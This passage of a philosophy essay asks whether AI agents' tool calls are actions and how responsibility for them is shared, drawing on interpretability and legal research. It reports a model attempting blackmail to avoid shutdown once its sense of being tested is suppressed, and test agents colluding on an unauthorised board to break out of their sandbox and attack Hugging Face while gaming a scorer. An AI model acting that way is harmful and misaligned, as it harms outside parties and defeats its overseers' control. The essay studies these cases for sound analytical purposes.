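In a separate test, Lindsey told models that a researcher might inject a "thought" into them and asked whether they noticed one. Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and correctly named the injected concept about 20% of the time when it was injected at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the publicly released models claimed to notice one.

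The 20% success rate does not apply to the test with inserted words. The two abilities seem to rely on different parts of the network, since the injected thoughts had the most effect about two thirds of the way through Opus 4.1, while the bread patterns had the most effect slightly past halfway.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injected-thought test on large open-source models. Those models also detected that something had happened, but they often couldn't identify what, and they tended to guess common words for concrete things. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found no false alarms across a variety of prompts. They traced the ability mainly to the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Lindsey is a co-author, so this isn't an independent check.

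The ability also seems easy to strengthen. Macar and colleagues removed the internal directions that make a model refuse requests, which improved detection by about 50%. They also report that Rivera and Africa (2026) trained models to detect up to 95.5% of injections and name 71.2% of concepts that weren't in that training.

The finding about content matters most. Someone whose wrist you grab knows both that something interfered with her and what she was doing before it happened. If models can detect only that something is unusual, a model could correctly disown "bread" without any idea of what it would have said instead. It could then sort outputs into expected and unexpected ones, but that is far less than knowing what it is doing.

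### Choosing the rhyme first

When a model writes a rhyming couplet, it could write the second line without looking ahead and search for a rhyme at the end, or it could choose the rhyme first and write towards it. Anthropic researchers traced this latter kind of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025).

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tested the idea with a new tool. They wanted to find the internal states that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it ever does. Write h(t) for the numbers that some layer of the network holds at token t. The researchers measured how much a small change in those numbers affects the last layer, at that token and all later ones, and averaged the result over a thousand texts:

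J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), for t′ ≥ t

To read a state, they multiply it by J and convert the result into a score for every token, using the network's own final step, W:

scores = softmax(W · norm(J · h(t)))

The highest-scoring tokens are the ones that the state tends, on average, to make the model say sooner or later. Averaging is meant to separate what a model could say from what it happens to say in one text.

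Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to write a line to follow "The soldier marched into the night". At the start of the second line, the readout already contained "fight", and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". The researchers then swapped the amounts of "fight" and "light" in the model's internal states, changing nothing else, and the model ended the line with "morning light".

The exchange also changed an earlier word, from "coming" to "morning", to suit the new ending, so the planned rhyme was helping to determine the words that led up to it. If only the last word had changed, "fight" might have been just a forecast of how the line would end, with no effect on the earlier words.

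That result comes from only one couplet, but the same method worked on larger sets of prompts. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to think of a spider without mentioning it. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this type, such swaps produced the matching new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. In another test, the model had to repeat its last choice between A and B if the outcome had made it happy and switch if it had made it sad. The readout showed words like "repeat" or "switch" before the model answered, and swapping the two strategies reversed its choice.

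These experiments count against the view that a model just picks one word after another. They support the view that some of its outputs come from states that settle in advance what it will do, which is much of what Davidson required of an intention. They don't show that the plan means anything to the model, as Keshet requires. They also don't show guidance in Frankfurt's sense, because the researchers changed the model's aim without obstructing its progress towards that aim. They could test for guidance by inserting an awkward word halfway through the line and checking whether the model still reached "light".

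The readout is also limited as evidence of intentions because it is a list of single tokens with no grammar. If "cancel" and "Thursday" appeared in the calendar agent's readout, the agent might be planning to cancel the meeting, expecting the client to cancel, or thinking about last week. An intention is always *to do* something, and a list of words can't express that. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the model may organise these concepts in ways that their tool can't detect.

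Anthropic's researchers built the tool and tried it on the company's own models, so outside checks are important. Anthropic invited comments from several experts, and its introduction to them says that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of the findings on a model with public weights. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) includes comments from Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists whose theory of human consciousness inspired the work. They call the work a landmark but warn against close comparisons with people, partly because the model has no body and no lasting memory of events.

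### Routine parts of an output

A typist can know what her letter says without knowing which finger typed the "e". Gurnee and colleagues found a similar division in language models. They gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in languages such as Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its internal states. The model then identified the language as French when asked, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author who wrote in that language. But when it had to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish.

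They found the same with line lengths. A model that continues a text with short lines has to track how many characters it has written so it can start a new line in the right place. While it did this, no numbers appeared in the readout, and changing the count there didn't move the line breaks. But when the researchers asked for the number of characters in a line, numbers appeared, and the same change made the model answer 65 instead of 46. Across eleven passages, the model nearly always managed both tasks.

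The study isn't about basic actions, but its result helps answer whether the tokens of a tool call are separate steps in a plan. If the calendar agent handles brackets and commas as Sonnet 4.5 handles line breaks, it has a reportable plan to email the client but no such plan for the punctuation. The call would then be the lowest-level item in its plan, much as Hornsby's walker simply walks. If changing the count had moved the line breaks, that would have been evidence against this view, because even routine details would have passed through states that the model can report. However, the study didn't test tool calls, and a model using an unfamiliar format might well have to plan every bracket.

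The Spanish passages also show that a model's account of what it is doing can fail to match what it does. If a person said she was writing French while writing good Spanish, we would be puzzled, and we would trust what she wrote over what she said. The researchers caused the mismatch in the model, but they could do so only because the states behind its report weren't the ones that kept it writing in Spanish.

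### Defending a choice that somebody else made

Lindsey's models disowned a word when asked about it, and Gurnee and colleagues tested what happens when nobody asks. They first found out which of two options Sonnet 4.5 preferred on questions without an obvious right answer, such as whether to improve animal welfare or keep food cheap. Then they started its reply with the option it had rejected and let it continue.

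Right after the forced choice, the word "BUT", in capitals, became prominent in the readout. It was much weaker when the researchers forced the preferred option, and in the version of the model not yet trained as an assistant. Even so, the model argued for the forced option in 88% of cases and stopped writing in 11%. In the one remaining case, it backed down, but only to say that it had no preferences. When the researchers forced a factual mistake or a choice that plainly didn't suit the person described, such as a campaigner against high living costs voting for higher food prices, the model argued for the forced answer only 3% of the time.

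The forced choice seems to have left a specific trace of conflict with the model's own preference, because "BUT" does not only show that the model predicts a correction. After factual mistakes, the model nearly always corrected itself or stopped, yet "BUT" was much weaker. If the same trace had appeared after the preferred option, it would only have been a reaction to text the model had not produced itself.

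The trace in this experiment suggests that the model has preferences that a forced output can violate, as we would expect if only some of its outputs are its own. But Keshet could point to the 88%, since someone who cared about animal welfare and found herself apparently voting against it would surely protest before listing the advantages of cheap food.

But people are less reliable about this than we might hope. Dehaene and Naccache mention studies of "choice blindness", in which experimenters secretly switch what people have chosen, and many then explain why they chose the thing they had rejected. We conclude that their explanations are poor evidence of what they chose and why, not that they never choose anything.

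### What reasoning text tells us

The calendar agent's 400 tokens of reasoning text seem to show its plan. We might treat them as an earlier act that helped produce the tool call, or as a statement of what the agent intends. The evidence for these two interpretations is different.

There is some evidence that a model's written reasoning helps produce its answer. Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the strongest reportable states in Sonnet 4.5 while it solved maths problems. This did much less damage when the model wrote out its steps than when it had to answer at once. They think the model had written down what it would otherwise have had to hold in its internal states. If the written steps played no part in reaching the answer, we would expect the suppression to do about as much damage either way. If the steps do help cause the answer, then on Danto's causal definition the answer would not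 be basic.

Something a model mentions in its reasoning text can also influence what it does. In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 runs a company's email and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The model wrote in its reasoning text that the situation was a test in 71% of runs, and it didn't attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. After the researchers removed the internal directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", the model called the situation a test in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

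The suspicion of being tested was therefore one of the things holding the model back, and the remark in the reasoning text correctly identified it. If the number of attempts had stayed at zero, the remark would have looked irrelevant to the model's behavior. However, the suspicion wasn't the main influence, since the model still refused in most runs and gave ethical reasons. The experiment also doesn't show whether *writing* the remark made any difference, because removing the internal state removed most of the remarks as well. Testing that would require deleting the remark from the reasoning text while leaving the internal state unchanged.

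Other results are less encouraging. Dehaene and colleagues cite earlier work by the same group in which a model's account of how it added numbers had little to do with how it got the answer. When Lindsey planted "bread" in a model, the model offered its own story instead of the true cause, which was a pattern that a researcher had added. In another of Gurnee and colleagues' examples, Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results. Its internal states contained "fake" and "injection", but its reply left the results out without saying why.

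None of these figures measures how often reasoning text names what actually decided the answer. We could estimate that for the calendar agent by planting an influence of our own. Suppose we colour some meetings red, and the agent cancels 60 out of 100 red meetings but only 20 out of 100 similar meetings in black. The colour then accounts for about 40 of the 60 cancellations. If the reasoning text mentions the colour in only 5 of them, it names the deciding factor in at most 5 cases out of 40, or one in eight. (These numbers are invented.)

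Even with so low a rate, cancelling could still be the agent's action. An office worker who is more likely to cancel meetings written in red ink, without knowing it, still cancels them. But the rate would show that we can't rely on the text to learn the agent's reasons, so we would be less sure under which description the cancellation was intentional.

An agent that writes "I'll cancel Thursday's meeting" is announcing what it will do, and it can be right about that without knowing how its mind works. "I cancelled it because it was less urgent" explains a choice, which people and models often do badly. We can also test the announcement directly by changing it to "I'll move Thursday's meeting". If the agent then writes a call that moves the meeting, the sentence at least helped settle what the agent did. If the agent cancels the meeting anyway, its plan was somewhere other than in that sentence.

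## How far responsibility extends from a basic action

If we grant that the calendar agent performed a basic action when it wrote the tool call, then by the accordion effect it also emailed the client, cancelled his meeting and annoyed him, all by writing the call. If the client then took his business elsewhere, and the consultant ran short of money and dismissed her assistant, we might even say that the agent put the assistant out of work.

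But if a human secretary had sent the same email on the consultant's instructions, she too would have caused the assistant to lose her job, and few people would blame the secretary for it. Describing an act by its more distant effects doesn't show that the agent is to blame for them.

### Five senses of "responsible"

In 1949 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart suggested that we say "he did it" mainly to hold someone responsible, not to describe what happened. If that were true, every longer description of an act would be a further charge against the agent. Feinberg's essay "Action and Responsibility" (1965), which named the accordion effect, was partly a reply to Hart. Feinberg pointed out that calling someone responsible can mean at least five different things.

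| Sense | Example |
|---|---|
| Causality | A power cut was responsible for the email's late arrival |
| Simple agency | The agent wrote the call |
| Causal agency | The agent annoyed the client |
| Fault | The agent was careless in cancelling again |
| Liability | The consultant owes the client a refund |

The accordion effect takes us only from simple agency to causal agency. It does not determine whether anyone was at fault or who has to pay.

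How much we include in what an agent did also depends partly on vocabulary. "Annoy" means to cause annoyance, so a single verb can include the client's reaction in what the agent did. English has no verb for causing someone's employer to run out of money. Such gaps in the language can't determine how far blame extends.

### Knowledge and control

Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, gives the two traditional conditions for being responsible for an act. The agent must have control over the act and be aware of it, its moral significance and its consequences.

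The calendar agent could perform the same basic action, writing exactly the same tool call, in three different runs. In the first, its input includes a note from the consultant saying that this client will leave if she cancels again. In the second, no such note exists. In the third, the note is in a file that the agent could have opened but didn't. A human secretary would be to blame for losing the client in the first case but not in the second. In the third, it would depend on whether a reasonable secretary would have opened the file. To judge the agent by a similar standard, we would need to know what we can reasonably expect of such a system, and nobody has settled that.

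As with the unrequested complaint to a customer, the company that built the agent can foresee a kind of mistake without foreseeing the particular email. Suppose it knows from its tests that one cancellation in a thousand is a bad mistake, and its customers' agents cancel 200,000 meetings a week. The company can't predict which clients will suffer, but it can expect about 200 of them to do so each week. (These figures are invented.)

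The agent, the consultant and the company also control different things. The agent can affect the wording of the call, the consultant can require her approval before any email goes out, and the company can decide whether to offer that option. These differences bear on the worry about "responsibility gaps", which Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, describes as cases where AI causes harm and nobody meets the conditions of control and knowledge. Kiener thinks the real difficulty is an abundance of responsibility. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) also denies that autonomous AI creates a gap. The gap looks smaller if we ask who could have prevented mistakes of that kind instead of who controlled the tool call.

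### When someone else acts in between

In *Causation in the Law* (1959), H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré describe a man who throws a lit cigarette into bracken. If a breeze spreads the flames and a forest burns down, he caused the fire. But if the flames are about to die out and a second man deliberately pours petrol on them, the second man caused it. Hart and Honoré hold that a free, deliberate and informed act by another person normally breaks the causal chain, whereas a breeze or a reflex does not.

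By this rule, the calendar agent probably didn't cause the assistant's dismissal, because the consultant chose to dismiss her. It is less clear whether the agent caused the client's departure, because someone who leaves after three cancellations is reacting to provocation.

The rule also has the awkward consequence that attributing actions to AI systems would give people an excuse. If the agent's tool call was a free, deliberate and informed act, it came between the consultant's request and the cancellation, so neither she nor the company caused the cancellation.

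But a basic action need not be free, deliberate or informed. A child who posts a letter for her father performs basic actions, and so does a clerk who follows a misleading instruction, yet neither stops responsibility from extending back to the person who instructed them. We can therefore grant that the tool call was the agent's own act and still trace responsibility for the cancellation to the consultant.

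Feinberg thought the rule was too simple even for free human acts. In "Causing Voluntary Actions" he argued that the more we can expect someone's behaviour, the less it breaks the causal chain, whether or not the behaviour is voluntary. Suppose a man leaves his car keys and a crate of beer with some teenagers who have crashed a car before. They drive off freely, but his act is still a cause of what happens next because he could have expected them to do it. If Feinberg is right, a company can't use its system's free choices as an excuse when it could have expected them.

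### Whom people judge to be the cause

Hart and Honoré believed they were describing common sense, so how people actually judge such cases is relevant. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) ran five online studies in which participants from Britain and the United States read about an AI system that hacked hundreds of bank accounts after a conversation with a user called Henry Brown. Participants then rated each party separately, from 0 to 100, on how far it caused the losses and how much it was to blame. The ratings didn't have to add up to 100.

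In the first study, with 50 participants, Brown asked the system only to "generate money quickly", and the system chose to hack the accounts. People rated the system at 80 for causing the losses and Brown at 42. The second study, with about 160 participants, varied who decided what.

| Who chose the goal and the method | Cause: user | Cause: AI | Blame: user | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user chose both | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
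| The user asked for money, and the AI chose hacking | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chose both | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

When Brown ordered the crime, people traced its cause past the system to him. Carro and Lagnado contrast this with an earlier experiment in which both parties were human and people generally regarded the person who carried out the act as its main cause.

Brown's rating may have fallen from the first row to the second because the system's freedom to choose the method broke the causal chain. But he asks for a crime in the first row and makes an innocent request in the second, so it may also have fallen because he had done nothing wrong. The third study allows a better comparison because it swapped the roles. When an AI system told a person to generate money and the person decided to hack, the AI's causal rating was below 30, whereas Brown got about 50 for giving a system the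 same vague instruction. Participants therefore seem to have treated a person's choice as a more complete break in the causal chain than an AI system's choice, though they may also just find it odd to say that an AI system caused what a person did.

The fourth study added the company that developed the system. In one version, the company knew from its tests that the system could attack banks but released it anyway. In the other, the company skipped the tests. People judged the company to be about as much of a cause as the user when he had ordered the crime, and about as much of a cause as the AI when he had made the innocent request. Mentioning the company lowered the user's ratings but hardly changed the AI's.

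The last study is relevant to where the system ends, because it divided the AI into a language model that planned the hack and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. When the system had chosen the method, people rated the tool 78 and the model 69 for causing the losses. The user's rating was 25, compared with 51 in the earlier study, which described a single system but had the user make the same request and the same accounts lose money. A company's lawyer and a user's lawyer could get quite different reactions from a jury just by dividing the same system differently.

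These studies are weaker evidence about whether people think AI systems act, because participants had already read that the AI "took the initiative" and made its decision "autonomously". All five studies also used the same bank robbery, and people might judge a cancelled meeting quite differently.

### Could the system itself be to blame?

Semler distinguishes two kinds of moral agent. A *deontic* moral agent can do something morally wrong, while a *responsible* moral agent can also be accountable for it. A man who steals his colleague's dog because someone has threatened him has acted wrongly but is not responsible. Semler thinks some agents are always in roughly this position, including children old enough to know that hitting people is wrong.

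Performing actions is only one of the requirements for doing wrong. A lion acts when it kills a gazelle, but it does nothing morally wrong because it has no idea of right and wrong. Following moral rules isn't enough either. A toddler who shares his toys only to get more playtime would stop sharing if refusing got him more. Semler concludes that a deontic moral agent needs moral concepts. One sign of having a concept is being able to combine it freely with others. For example, someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary can also think that cats are cute. The calendar agent might show a similar ability if it usually treated moving a meeting as harmless but recognised that it would be wrong to move one the client had arranged around a funeral.

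Accountability also requires the agent to be able to recognise moral reasons as reasons, change its behaviour accordingly, and understand why an act matters morally. Semler illustrates the need for understanding with Huckleberry Finn, who protects Jim, an escaped slave, although he believes he ought to turn him in. Huck responds to what makes the act right, but in Semler's view he lacks the understanding needed to deserve full praise.

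Semler holds that an AI system could in principle meet all these requirements without being conscious, but that existing systems don't. In her view, they can't act intentionally because they have no mental states, and they have very little moral competence. If we grant that the tool call is an action, only the objection about competence remains. That judgement dates from January 2025, and it is more likely than the one about mental states to be wrong about newer systems.

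Altehenger, Menges and Schulte argue that some AI systems can be blameworthy in a weaker sense, which philosophers call *attributability* and distinguish from accountability. In this sense, an act reflects badly on an agent because it expresses what the agent cares about. Altehenger and colleagues think that the behaviour of some AI systems can show a good or bad "quality of will". They rely on a theory by Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder, on which an agent wants something, roughly, when a learning system in the agent treats it as a reward.

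Suppose the calendar agent keeps cancelling on clients who have pleaded with it not to, even when it could easily move the meetings. That pattern would suggest that it cares about an empty calendar and not about the clients. A single cancellation caused by an unlucky random draw would not suggest that. On this view, we could fairly call the agent inconsiderate if it repeatedly cancelled in this way, without thinking that it deserves punishment.

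This seems reasonable, but Arpaly and Schroeder's theory fits a system in training better than a deployed one. After training, the network may no longer contain anything that treats an empty calendar as a reward. A defender could reply that people don't lose their desires when they stop learning from them, though Keshet would object that the network never contained a desire.

Whether an agent deserves blame is a separate question from whether blaming it is useful. *The Point of Blaming AI Systems* (Altehenger and Menges, 2023) argues that blaming AI systems can serve many of the functions of blaming people, which gives us some reason to do it. For example, an agent that keeps notes could record a client's complaint and treat him better next time. That would make the complaint useful, but it wouldn't show that the agent deserved it.

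Wasserziehr, in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, shares the worry that treating AI as a moral agent excuses its makers. But blaming one party need not reduce the blame on another, since a robber is no less guilty because he had a getaway driver. Carro and Lagnado's results are mixed on whether people reason this way. Participants who blamed the AI still held its developer responsible, but they held the user less responsible as the number of other parties grew.

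### The voluntary act in criminal law

Criminal lawyers also ask where conduct begins. Under the Model Penal Code, a 1962 model statute that many American states have drawn on, a person is guilty only if his guilt is based on conduct that includes a voluntary act or a failure to do something he was physically able to do. The code defines an act as a bodily movement. Reflexes, convulsions and movements during sleep are not voluntary, nor is any other movement that isn't a product of the person's "effort or determination".

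Whatever philosophers decide, this definition counts the consultant's pressing Enter as an act but excludes the calendar agent's tool call, because the agent has no body.

The word "includes" matters because the voluntary act needn't be the last thing that happened. In *People v. Decina* (1956), New York's highest court considered the case of a driver who had killed four children when he lost control of his car during an epileptic seizure. He did nothing voluntary during the seizure, but he had chosen to drive alone knowing he was prone to seizures, and the court let the prosecution go ahead. A prosecutor could similarly treat someone's decision to run an AI system as the voluntary act if that person knew the system was likely to do serious harm.

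Michael Moore defends the act requirement in *Act and Crime* (1993). He argues that every action is a bodily movement caused by a volition, which is an intention to make a simple movement. Like Davidson, he thinks a killing is the same event as the movement by which the killer does it. On his view, the thousands of acts that legal codes forbid, such as killing, forging and trespassing, are all bodily movements that have certain effects or happen in certain circumstances.

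Moore was writing about people. A defender of AI actions might reply to Velasquez that a system's output could take the place of a bodily movement, but on Moore's account the output would still need a volition behind it. Changing the definition of an act does not help settle whether AI systems have intentions.

In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch consider whether the criminal law could apply to AI systems directly. They answer the usual objection, that a machine can't have a guilty mind, by suggesting that the law could borrow a mental state from the people behind the system, as it does with corporations, create offences that require no guilty mind, or perhaps one day treat some of a system's own states as intentions. They therefore don't think punishing AI would be incoherent, but they advise against it because more modest changes to the law governing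 people would deal with most of the same harms with fewer drawbacks.

An offence that requires no guilty mind normally still requires an act. For a calendar agent to be convicted of such an offence, the legislature would have to stop defining acts as bodily movements. If philosophers showed that tool calls are basic actions, that might be a reason to change the definition, but it wouldn't itself change the law.

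### Keeping responsibility with people

Gervais and Nay think lawyers can largely avoid these questions. They argue that courts use the concept of legal intent to decide which promises count, who deserves punishment and who should bear a risk, and that it has never been simply a report of what was in someone's mind. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm said he had been joking. The court held him to it because the buyer had reasonably taken him to be serious.

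American statutes already recognise contracts that "electronic agents" make without a person reviewing them at the time. According to Gervais and Nay, the decision to use the system for such transactions supplies the intent a contract requires. So if the calendar agent books a hotel room, the consultant has to pay, even though she never thought about that hotel. The human act the contract depends on is her setting the agent to work, and we don't need to know whether the agent intended anything.

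Gervais and Nay propose separating a system's legal status from the question of whose conduct its outputs count as. For example, a court deciding whether a chatbot misled someone could treat the chatbot's conduct as the company's without recognizing the chatbot as a legal person.

Treating an AI system's act as the company's intention works best where the aim is to protect people who rely on appearances. It is harder to accept in criminal law, where a conviction for an intentional crime implies that someone deserves condemnation. If nobody at a company wanted its system to steal, treating the theft as the company's intention would misdescribe what its staff did wrong. Gervais and Nay therefore look to offences of recklessness and endangerment, which concern the decision to release or use a risky system.

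A small Canadian case shows that a court may need to say little about a machine's agency. After his grandmother died in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada's policy didn't allow applications after travel, and the airline refused to refund the difference.

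In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for what its website told people. It found the airline negligent and ordered it to pay Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

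The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the tribunal didn't consider whether a chatbot can act. But winning that argument probably wouldn't have helped the airline. If an employee had given Moffatt the same wrong answer, the employee would certainly have acted, and Air Canada would still have had to pay.

### Seven hundred agents and one attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents to test whether they could find and exploit security flaws, and meant each to work alone. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them began communicating on a message board that nobody had authorised. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 joined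 the attack. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and the agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

The agents also divided the work. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes some agents looking for ways in and others concentrating on communication or coordination. METR found that one agent sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of those on the board while it was active. Other agents often passed on parts of their assignments. Of 30 agents METR picked at random, nine had at some point received work traceable to that coordinator.

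If tool calls are basic actions, each step of the attack was the act of the agent whose run produced the call. The runs had different tasks and histories, and some agents read the board and declined to take part. One of them wrote that what the others were doing was "clearly unethical". This is another reason to count agents by run and not by model. Two models were involved, and most of the activity came from an internal research model.

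The model does help explain why the attack happened. OpenAI reports that training had reinforced increasingly complex kinds of cheating, which may have contributed. But in a later test, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold with the harness and instructions that ChatGPT uses. So even this tendency depends on the harness and instructions as well as the model.

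It is less clear what the coordinator did. It directed other agents by sending out assignments, but if they acted freely, Hart and Honoré's rule implies that the coordinator didn't cause what they did. In another exchange, one agent stopped because it recognised that it shouldn't harm real systems outside the test. A second agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first went ahead, apparently taking this as permission. Someone who acts on a false belief that she has permission isn't fully informed, so here the second agent's message remains among the causes of what followed.

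Many others had no such misunderstanding. METR reports that agents realised the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected it to help the group. In a person, this would meet the knowledge condition and probably count as evidence of moral concepts in Semler's sense. But a language model might write the word "unethical" without it influencing what the model does next. The agents that refused at least acted in line with what they wrote. An experiment, such as deleting the remarks from the reasoning text, would be needed to find out whether they made any difference to the agents that joined.

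No single agent carried out the whole attack, but we can say that the agents did it together, as we would of a team of carpenters, without treating the group as a further agent. The agents had conventions for telling one another to wait or stop, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest. But they also got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause. Blaming the group would also have little point, because it existed only in runs that have since ended.

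OpenAI says that no human directed the attack. If so, nobody at the company attacked Hugging Face the way Volkswagen's engineers cheated on emissions tests. But people there started the tests and decided whether to continue them, and some had relevant information. In late May, an internal team saw an agent use a message board and gain forbidden internet access. After a security alert on June 27, staff traced suspicious activity to a run of the same test, but the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop it, according to OpenAI's technical report. The company resumed testing on July 7, after an outage and some repairs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from that report that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

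OpenAI could therefore have foreseen that agents would break out of the test again, though perhaps not that they would attack Hugging Face. It also had control, since it could have stopped the tests or monitored them better. OpenAI estimates that its current system for monitoring reasoning text would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Although this estimate was made in hindsight, the company was already using such monitoring elsewhere and had not applied it to these tests.

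It is harder to say which person was to blame. The leaders who handled the outage in July did not understand why the message board mattered, and the team that had noticed one in May may not have had the authority to stop the tests. Perhaps no individual had both the knowledge and the control that blame requires. Gervais and Nay point out that courts can convict a corporation by combining what different people in it knew. By that reasoning, OpenAI could be responsible for letting the tests continue even if no employee was, and even if every step of the attack was some AI agent's own basic action.
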